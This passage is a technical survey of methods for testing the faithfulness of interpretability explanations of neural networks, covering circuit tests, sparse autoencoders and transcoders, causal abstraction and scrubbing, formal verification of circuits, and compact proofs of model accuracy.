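Two of the six circuits came from compiled programs and the other four from trained transformers. The induction circuit completes repeated text, such as the second "Dursley" in a sentence. The docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

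| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed every test, and the circuits that passed some of the tests were in much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

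These tests are strict, and the published circuits are far from arbitrary. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. But passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not refute the property. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

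A circuit of attention heads shows where information flows, but a single head or neuron may handle several kinds of information. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting the features overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It takes an activation vector x, computes a much longer vector z, and rebuilds x from it:

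z = ReLU(W_e x + b), x̂ = W_d z

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes activity in z, so only a few entries are active for any one token. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the matching column of W_d is the direction the feature adds to the activation. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries.

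A *transcoder* has the same form but a different target. Its input x is the input of an MLP, and it learns to predict that MLP's output:

‖MLP(x) − W_d z‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model, while a transcoder can replace one of the model's computations. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

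*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a well-known use of a cross-layer transcoder. Anthropic researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and activated a California feature instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The changed answer came from the original model, so the experiment could have refuted the explanation. But the features still belong to the transcoder, and two different mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test.

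### Labels that predict activations

These training formulas don't require features to be understandable to people, so researchers have to work out what the features mean after training. A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, and researchers usually show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and ask it to write a label.

Researchers score a feature's label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on texts that were not used to write the label. In *simulation* scoring, a language model reads the label and guesses the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. In *detection*, the language model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the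 feature. A high score does not show what the feature does in the network, and the label may describe something that merely tends to occur alongside what activates the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind Adebayo and colleagues' test of heatmaps to these labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token vectors, while in others every weight was random. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each token, even when a word was repeated. A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

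In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the versions with random weights scored relatively low, so the labels were somewhat informative there. But a high average score on a large model is not evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

Networks with random weights can produce predictable features because language has structure that random weights don't erase. If the token "Stark" always starts as the same vector, a random network still turns it into a recognizable pattern. One feature from a fully random network was active on "Stark" in the names Starkville and Tony Stark. Its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds like an abstract concept but misses the repeated token "Stark".

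Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate labels. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore criticize the average label score, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features.

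### Descriptions of activations in plain English

In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which replace the list of features with a written description. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and describes it in a few short fragments. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, produces an activation ĥ from the description. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

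According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reconstructions from text descriptions captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations at one layer for three Claude models. This score measures how well the text identifies a vector, not whether the text is true. The training objective does not require readable text. The descriptions stay in fluent English because the verbalizer first learns from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty then keeps it close to that style.

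The researchers therefore backed up their main findings in other ways. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme, one description said Claude intended to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the activation influences the choice of word, which a reconstruction score cannot show. It does not settle whether the state is an intention, as the description said, or just a tendency to produce a certain word. Anthropic reads the descriptions for general themes and confirms those themes with other methods.

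### Causal abstraction

The tests so far mostly check whether a part of the network matters. *Causal abstraction* tests whether the steps of a readable algorithm correspond to states inside the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y at some location L and then adds z.

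The test is an *interchange intervention*. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at L with the one from (4, 5, 6). If L really holds x + y, it now holds 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. In general, for inputs a and a′,

algorithm(a, with S taken from a′) = network(a, with L taken from a′)

If this equation holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar one holds for the location of z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. There are 1,000 combinations of three digits, and so a million pairs. Showing that both equations hold for all of them would be a proof by exhaustion.

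Geiger and colleagues also ran about a million pairs for each location they tested in a real language model, BERT, but drew these pairs from a sample of 1,000 examples. They had trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not", and it reached 88.5 per cent accuracy on test examples. The candidate algorithm first worked out the relation between matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, and then combined these relations.

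They did not expect the equation to hold for every pair, so they looked for the largest group of examples in which every pair satisfied it. For almost every step of the algorithm, they found a location in BERT with a sizeable group. An LSTM, an older type of network that solved only 46 per cent of test examples, had much smaller groups. They found each group by checking which pairs satisfied the equation, so the search gives no rule for deciding whether a new sentence belongs.

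Later work often reports *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of interventions that give the same output in the algorithm and the network. The definition of causal abstraction in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) covers every input and every intervention on the network. An accuracy of 95 per cent on sampled pairs of inputs estimates how nearly the network meets that definition on similar pairs. The result also depends on guessing the right algorithm and location. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong candidates may miss structure that is there.

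### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns a hypothesis about a model into a list of activations that should be interchangeable, then swaps as many as possible at once. Suppose a model reads three numbers and checks whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C does not matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test may replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both above 3. It may replace C's activation with one from any input.

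The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each important component, it picks a random input that matches the current input on the feature the component is supposed to represent, then repeats the process for the components feeding into it. All other components get activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before on average.

Redwood Research first applied this to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. On a scale where 100 per cent is the original model's performance and 0 per cent is the result with shuffled labels, a detailed account of the first two heads scored 88 per cent, a detailed account of the third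 scored 84 per cent, and both together scored 72 per cent. The hypothesis was therefore partly right, and adding detail exposed more of its errors.

The second test concerned induction heads, which predict that a pair of tokens seen earlier will occur again. Under the textbook description, a two-layer model kept only 35 per cent of its performance. It kept 86 per cent when the team allowed information to flow along more routes, including comparisons of three tokens in a row.

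A good score shows that the swaps allowed by the hypothesis preserve average performance on the dataset, but the hypothesis may still be false. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can even score better by ignoring heads that lower performance on the chosen task, such as the negative name movers.

In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, called the negative results the project's core contribution. Shlegeris wrote that these results had led the team to abandon interpretability, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Shlegeris recommended judging methods by their performance on practical tasks instead. A commenter replied that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same test.

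### Four axioms and a 2-SAT transformer

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by the model's final performance, so a hypothesis can pass even if some of its intermediate steps are wrong. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) also requires the intermediate steps to match the model's. Its approach borrows from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing programs using simplified values.

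Divide the network t into steps and the readable program into the same number of steps h_1, h_2 and so on. Let T_i be the network's first i steps run in order, H_i the program's first i steps, and R_i the rest of the network after step i. A function α_i translates the network's activations after step i into the program's symbols, and γ_i translates symbols back into activations. For inputs x from a distribution D, each of these equations must hold with probability at least 1 − ε at every step i:

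1. *Prefix equivalence*: α_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(α_0(x))
2. *Component equivalence*: α_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(α_i−1(T_i−1(x)))
3. *Prefix replaceability*: t(x) = R_i(γ_i(H_i(α_0(x))))
4. *Component replaceability*: t(x) = R_i(γ_i(h_i(α_i−1(T_i−1(x)))))

The equivalence axioms are tested by comparing internal states, and the replaceability axioms by putting parts of the program into the network and comparing outputs. The prefix versions are necessary because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the ten together could be wrong on half of the inputs.

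The main test case was a two-layer transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula of ten clauses, such as "x0 or not x2", over up to five true-or-false variables. The network must classify whether some assignment of values makes every clause true, and it was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas.

Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under different assignments from the 32 possible. A high value on any of these neurons makes the network output "satisfiable".

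They described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simple version lists the assignments that switch each neuron on. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron, because some assignments make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95 per cent confidence:

| Part of the program | Internal state differs | Output changes when the program replaces the network up to this point |
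|---|---|---|
| Clause reader | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple lists predict the network's answers better but its internal states much worse, so judging by outputs alone would have favored the less accurate account of the mechanism.

Researchers also have some choice in how they define the translation functions. For the replaceability tests, Palumbo and colleagues set each active neuron to 2, well above the threshold of 0.5 that counts as active. Without this change, the output differed on up to 13.5 per cent of formulas with the simple lists and 24.9 per cent with the trees. In a second case study, on a published account of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, the result depended on how the researchers compared internal values. The match was perfect when they treated two values as equal if both had the same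 effect on the output. When they instead rounded the values after the second step to one decimal place, the limit on the error rate was 100 per cent.

The limit of 0.004 per cent on the clause reader's error rate comes from a test of 80,000 formulas, all of which matched. If the true error rate were above 0.00374 per cent, or about 1 in 27,000, the chance of 80,000 matches in a row would have been less than 5 per cent. This limit applies only to the error rate on formulas from the same random generator. Ten different clauses over five variables can be arranged in about 3 million billion ways, so billions of mismatches could remain even if the error rate is below the limit.

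### The case for experimental evidence

Defenders of these methods reply that science rarely has anything better. Redwood Research calls explanations of networks *defeasible*, meaning that, unlike proofs, they can be overturned by later evidence even when well supported. Biologists accept such explanations of cells, and interpretability researchers have the added advantage that they can record every activation and repeat any intervention exactly. Wang and colleagues compare their circuit to a model organism, a species that biologists study closely because the findings may apply to other species.

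This is a sound defence of experiments that a wrong account would probably have failed, such as the California swap and the extra mention of Mary. It is a weaker defence of scores that a random network can match, or that researchers can raise by changing the patch. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, most studies used ad hoc evaluations, which made it difficult to compare methods.

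Researchers still rely on the known circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses this model and task partly because it can compare its findings with that circuit. The circuit's familiarity is a problem for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that seems to rediscover it may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main groups of heads and cites the original work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

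Experiments support a claim about inputs like the ones tested, but a model in use may receive others. For example, the sentences with a second Mary differ from the original templates by one harmless remark, but they are outside the set on which the circuit scored 87 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second Mary in these sentences, which their account of the circuit does not cover. Certifying a circuit over a whole region of inputs requires a verifier.

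## Circuits and replacement networks certified over whole regions

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) made a circuit's faithfulness a property that a verifier can prove. The circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output at every point in a continuous region. Their circuits come from small image networks. Ladner and Althoff applied a similar idea to the replacement networks of language models, one layer at a time.

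### Input robustness and patching robustness

Let f_G be the function that the full network G computes, C a circuit, and C̄ the components outside it. Let f_C(z | C̄ = α) be the circuit's output on input z when the components in C̄ have the patched values α.

*Input robustness* fixes the patch, for example at zero, and varies the input. The domain Z is a union of small boxes around a few known inputs. The circuit is input-robust if

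for every z in Z: ‖f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

*Patching robustness* fixes the input and varies the patch. Let H(Z) be the set of values that the outside components take when the full network runs on inputs from Z. The circuit is patching-robust if, for each known input x_j,

for every α in H(Z): ‖f_C(x_j | C̄ = α) − f_G(x_j)‖ ≤ δ

Faithfulness scores for the indirect-object circuit varied greatly with the choice of patch. Patching robustness replaces the single patch with a range of patches. This range contains only values that occur near the chosen inputs, so it often excludes zero.

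A circuit can be patching-robust without being input-robust. One example is the circuit that leaves out neuron b in the small two-input network, with a tolerance of 0.25 on y1. At (1, 0), y1 is 0.3 in the full network and 0.5 with b patched to zero, so the circuit passes. Near (1, 0) the gap is 0.2(x1 + x2). In the box where each input moves by up to 0.25, the gap reaches 0.3 at (1.25, 0.25), so the circuit is not input-robust over the box. The test for patching robustness keeps the input at (1, 0) and gives b every value it takes in the box, from 0.5 to 1.5. The circuit's y1 then stays between 0.2 and 0.4, within 0.1 of the full network's 0.3, so the circuit is patching-robust.

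### Circuit and network in one query

Verifiers check one condition on the output of one network, but these properties compare two networks. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which they call a Siamese encoding.

For input robustness, both halves receive the same input z, and the components outside the circuit are constants in the second half. The verifier tries to prove that the two halves' outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the first half receives any z from Z and the second half receives the fixed input x_j. Extra connections copy the values of the components outside the circuit from the first half to the second, so all the patched values come from the same z. A version with three branches checks both properties together.

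In the main experiments on classifiers, the condition limits only the logit of the correct class, so the circuit can satisfy it and still predict another class.

### Four kinds of minimality

The full network is always a faithful circuit of itself, so a proof of faithfulness is only informative if the circuit leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network built from XOR, written ⊕. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value combined with itself gives 0. The network has two binary inputs and six components:

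- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The output combines all six with XOR, and the duplicates cancel, leaving x2. Here a circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

| Kind | Requirement, besides faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
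| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | {v1} |

The set {v1, v2, v3} is not subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful. The set {v2, v4} is faithful, since x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and subset-minimal, since neither component works alone, but it has one more component than {v1}.

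The paper gives {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. This is a slip, because removing any one of the five components changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a correct example, because v6 can be removed without changing the output but v1 can't.

### Monotonicity and the greedy search

The basic search applies the deletion algorithm for sufficient feature sets to a network's components, going through them once from the output backwards and checking each one once. Repeating this pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of checks can grow quadratically with the number of components. A binary search needs only a logarithmic number of checks and guarantees quasi-minimality.

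On the XOR network, the greedy search removes v6 and then stops at five components, although v1 alone would be enough. It never tries removing two duplicates at once.

The search cannot get stuck like this if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, if removing a component breaks a circuit, no smaller circuit inside it that lacks the component can be faithful, so one pass returns a subset-minimal circuit. One pass is enough for sufficient feature sets for the same reason, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient.

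Under zero patching, faithfulness is not monotonic in general, because adding a component to the circuit can upset a cancellation. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if the circuit must match the network for every input in Z under every patch from a region Z′ that contains Z, and if one further condition holds. When a component joins the circuit, its true value on the current input replaces its patched value. Since that input also lies in Z′, the true value was already a permitted patch, so the larger circuit can produce no new outputs.

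The further condition is that if one input in Z′ gives some components their values and another input gives other components theirs, a single input in Z′ must produce the whole combination. Even the small two-input network violates this demanding condition. In the box around (1, 0), neuron a reaches 1.5 at (1.25, −0.25) and b reaches 1.5 at (1.25, 0.25), but both equal 1.5 only at (1.5, 0), which is outside the box. The guarantee of subset-minimality may therefore not apply to ordinary networks, although the proof that a circuit is faithful does not depend on this condition.

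Under monotonicity, the smallest circuit can also be found using hitting sets. A *blocking set* is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. The smallest set that contains at least one component from every blocking set, called a minimum hitting set, is a cardinally minimal circuit. For a digit classifier with 34 neurons, the search tested groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image. Sometimes the resulting set passed the faithfulness check, which proves that it is the smallest circuit if monotonicity holds. Otherwise, its size was a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and some greedy circuits matched that bound.

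### Results on four image networks

The experiments used four networks: a digit classifier (MNIST), a traffic-sign classifier (GTSRB), a classifier of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and the aircraft-taxiing network from the VeriX study (TaxiNet). The circuit components were single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit had to cover small boxes around three test images. For the classifiers, all three images came from the same class. There were at least 100 circuits per network.

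The comparison method ran the same greedy search but checked the tolerance only on the three images themselves. A verifier then tested whether its circuits held over the boxes. These are the results for input robustness, with zero patching:

| Network (components) | Sampling: size | Sampling: held over region | Sampling: time | Certified: size | Certified: held over region | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
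| CIFAR-10 (72) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (34) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (48) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (8) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100 per cent result follows from the method, since the search removes a component only after the verifier has proved the property that the evaluation tests. The failures of the sampled circuits are more informative. On every network, more than half of these circuits broke under changes so small that the altered images look almost identical to the originals. However, a search that checked many altered images, instead of three unaltered ones, might have done better.

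Both the tolerances and the regions affect what the proofs establish. For GTSRB, the correct logit could differ by up to 5, and each pixel could change by 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one of the usual 256 levels. For TaxiNet, the tolerance was 0.92, about the network's typical error.

Larger regions require larger circuits. For MNIST, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 of the 34 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 28.8 at 0.05. None of the sampled circuits held at the larger radius. For TaxiNet, a radius of 0.01 required 7.9 of the 8 filters. A proof over a wide region can therefore certify nearly the whole network, which explains very little.

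Hadad and colleagues also repeated the MNIST test, requiring the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. This is closer to what a reader wants from an explanation of a classification. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified ones, and held in 73 per cent of cases.

For patching robustness, the comparison circuits came from searches with zero or mean patches:

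| Network | Zero patching: size, held | Mean patching: size, held | Certified: size, held | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 100% | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 100% | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 100% | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 100% | 176 s |

These percentages exclude the 31 per cent of CIFAR-10 cases and 12 per cent of MNIST cases in which the check of a zero-patched or mean-patched circuit timed out. The CIFAR-10 circuits used a strict tolerance of 0.1 and left out only six or seven of the 72 filters.

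On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, with 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 compared with 19.9 for zero patching. In such a small region most neurons barely change, so a value patched in from a nearby image is close to the true one and the circuit does not need the neuron. A neuron's absence from the circuit then means only that its variation within the region does not matter.

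The proofs do not describe what the components do. To explain why one certified CIFAR-10 circuit needed an extra filter, the paper shows the filter's response to an altered picture of a bird. The filter responds strongly in the area below the bird, where much of the alteration lies. The paper's suggestion that this response may help stabilize the circuit is a plausible account based on one image.

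### Certifying that the search returns the same circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something else: that small changes to the set of example inputs would not change the circuit. They delete each example with probability p, run an existing search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, with a margin for sampling error. With 99.9 per cent confidence, its membership then survives any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

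r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For image networks, the usual settings were p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. These give a radius of r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Other settings reached r = 59.

The method needs no verifier for the network, so it works on GPT-2 small and on ResNet-101, a large image classifier. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit reached 100 per cent accuracy with 12.9 per cent of the model's edges, while the ordinary search needed 30 per cent of them.

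A stable circuit can still be unfaithful, because a search that always returned the same wrong circuit would pass a stability test. On one collection of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a bias towards that class would raise its score. These circuits may be useful classifiers, but they do not describe what the model does with those images, since the model nearly always gets them wrong.

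### Delta-equivalence in language models

Ladner and Althoff measure the largest error over a region that a sparse autoencoder makes in reproducing a model's activations, or a transcoder in reproducing an MLP's output. Let H_k be a set of activations at layer k. A sparse autoencoder SAE_k is *δ-equivalent* to the model on H_k if

for every h in H_k: ‖h − SAE_k(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

For a transcoder TC_k, the condition is

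for every h in H_k: ‖MLP_k(h) − TC_k(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest error in any coordinate of the vector. As with circuits, the verifier receives one combined network, which subtracts the replacement's output from the original's. The verifier computes a set that contains every possible difference and checks whether that set lies between −δ and δ in each coordinate.

The smallest true value, δ*, is usually too hard to compute, so Ladner and Althoff find lower and upper bounds on it. An attack searches the region for an activation with a large error, and δ* must be at least as large as any error it finds. For the upper bound, the program repeatedly runs the verifier on a candidate δ, halving it after a success and doubling it after a failure, then narrows the interval between a failed value and a proved one. The smallest proved value is the upper bound. For the first layer of Llama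 3.2 1B, whose sparse autoencoder has 131,072 features, the median lower bound was 0.055 and the median upper bound was 0.225 when the regions came from replacing one word.

The program builds each region from a sentence in a Wikipedia article. It picks a word with many meanings, paraphrases the text before that word, runs the model on every paraphrase, and records the activation at the chosen word. The region is the smallest box that contains all these activations.

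### Errors at different depths

For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the proved bound at layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes the paraphrases cause in the residual stream itself. The bounds were larger in later layers, and the transcoders generally had larger gaps than the sparse autoencoders. A loose verifier cannot explain the trend, because the errors found by the attack also grew. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the later replacements are arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation. But absolute errors may exaggerate the decline in faithfulness, because activations tend to grow as each layer adds to the residual stream.

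Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, found the opposite trend in Llama-3-8B with a different measure. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Their upper bound on the original model's average loss is the sum of this loss, the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, and allowances for unfamiliar features and sampling error. The bound holds with high probability for text from the same distribution.

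With the autoencoder at layer 4, the loss rose from 5.3 to 15.7 bits per token. At layer 30 it rose only to 6.2, and 10,000 text samples gave a bound of 7.9 bits. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 17.0 bits, and for the four layers tested from 4 to 16, no amount of data could have brought the bound below that. In GPT-2 small, depth made much less difference.

The two results are compatible. An error in an early layer passes through more of the model, which can amplify it, so a small error there may change the output more than a larger one near the end. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also average over ordinary text, while δ-equivalence covers the worst point in a box. Their test is also easier to pass. At layer 30, where the bound was best, the reconstruction still changed the model's most likely next token a third of the time.

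### Active features under synonym replacement

Ladner and Althoff also measured how far the 20 most active features can change within such a region. They used the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 with 10 features in common score 0.33. A minor change replaces one word with a synonym, a medium change replaces every content word before the target, and for a major change a language model rewrites the sentence. These are the averages over all layers after an attack:

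| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
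| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures measure robustness, not faithfulness. If a synonym changes the model's own state, the active features of a faithful replacement should change too. A useless replacement that always had the same 20 features active would get a perfect score of 1.

The attack can also use any point in the box, including activations that no sentence produces. In the paper's main example, "someone" becomes "somebody" in a request about culturing a laboratory sample. Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B originally had biological labels, and none of those four remained in the top eight at the attacked point. But that point came from a search of the box, so the example does not show that the new wording alone removes those features.

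### Training a replacement network for a tighter proof

Ordinary training rewards a sparse autoencoder for accuracy on clean text. *Verification-aware training* also penalizes the size of the set of errors that the verifier computes:

(1 − τ) × reconstruction error + τ × size of the error set

Ladner and Althoff set τ to 0.1 and retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2. The proved bound fell by about 90 per cent. The average number of features active on a clean input also fell, from 74 to 14, so the tighter bound did not come from using more features.

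The remaining error was large. With these settings, the median proved bound was about 50 for boxes with a median radius of 0.69. Retraining also worsened the fit very close to the original activations, raising the median bound from 11 to 30 in boxes with a radius of 0.01.

The same calculation can prove that a feature stays in the top 20. The verifier finds the lowest and highest activation each feature can have within the box. A feature must stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 passed this test. More may actually stay, because the test counts every competing feature at its maximum, and there may be no single point in the box where they all reach it.

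Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases. This supports their view that the model is fragile. But the prediction stayed the same for the other 79 per cent, so the result does not show that most of the top features should change.

A small δ would not make the list of features complete either. A replacement network with too few features may have none that represents a dangerous concept, and an auditor reading the active features would then miss that concept.

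### Chaining the layers together

Each of these proofs covers one replacement network at one layer. To cover a whole language model, Ladner and Althoff propose extending the two-step proof for the collision-avoidance network to more steps. The first box would contain the word vectors of all the permitted synonyms. For each block of the model, a verifier would prove that every input in the block's box leads to an output inside the next block's box. If every step succeeded, the δ-bounds at all layers would apply to every permitted sentence.

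At present, the boxes come from the paraphrases that the program ran. Another paraphrase may produce an activation outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The boxes are also too small to chain. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they would have to be about five times as large.

Enlarging the boxes weakens the bounds sharply. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes of equal size for every sentence at that layer, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median bound from 320 to 51,200 for the original autoencoder. For autoencoders retrained at each radius, it rose from 95 to 18,102. They suggest either using more computation to get tighter output sets or retraining blocks of the language model so that small changes in their inputs have less effect.

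## Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A verifier certifies a circuit by trying to prove that a given explanation is faithful. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an explanation to write proofs about a small transformer's accuracy. They first worked out how the transformer does its task, then judged that explanation by how good the resulting proofs were.

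If a network has finitely many possible inputs, running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the network, but it usually takes far too much computation. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent takes no computation, but the bound is useless. A good explanation makes it possible to write a *compact proof*, which takes less computation than trying every input and still gives a useful lower bound on accuracy.

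### From an explanation to a lower bound

Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a theorem that, for every network M with the same architecture,

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

Running C on the trained network completes the proof. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run, and its *tightness* is the bound divided by the true accuracy.

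Researchers use the explanation to choose which cases the program C can skip or group together. The theorem does not assume that the explanation is true, so a wrong explanation can make the bound lower but never false. Gross and colleagues compare this to patching the unexplained parts of the model with the values that would hurt accuracy most, instead of the random ones used in causal scrubbing.

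### The max-of-K transformer

The test case was a transformer that reads K numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models for K = 4, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

Leaving aside some small effects of position, the score of a possible answer c for the numbers t1 to t4 is

score(c) = Σ_i A_i × V(t_i, c) + D(t4, c)

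A_i is the share of attention that goes to t_i, V(t_i, c) is what copying t_i adds to the score of c, and D(t4, c) is what the last number adds directly, without passing through the attention head. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, while the direct path hardly matters. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In (12, 40, 25, 7), nearly all the attention goes to 40, but in (40, 39, 39, 39) only about 53 per cent does, so sequences like the second are harder.

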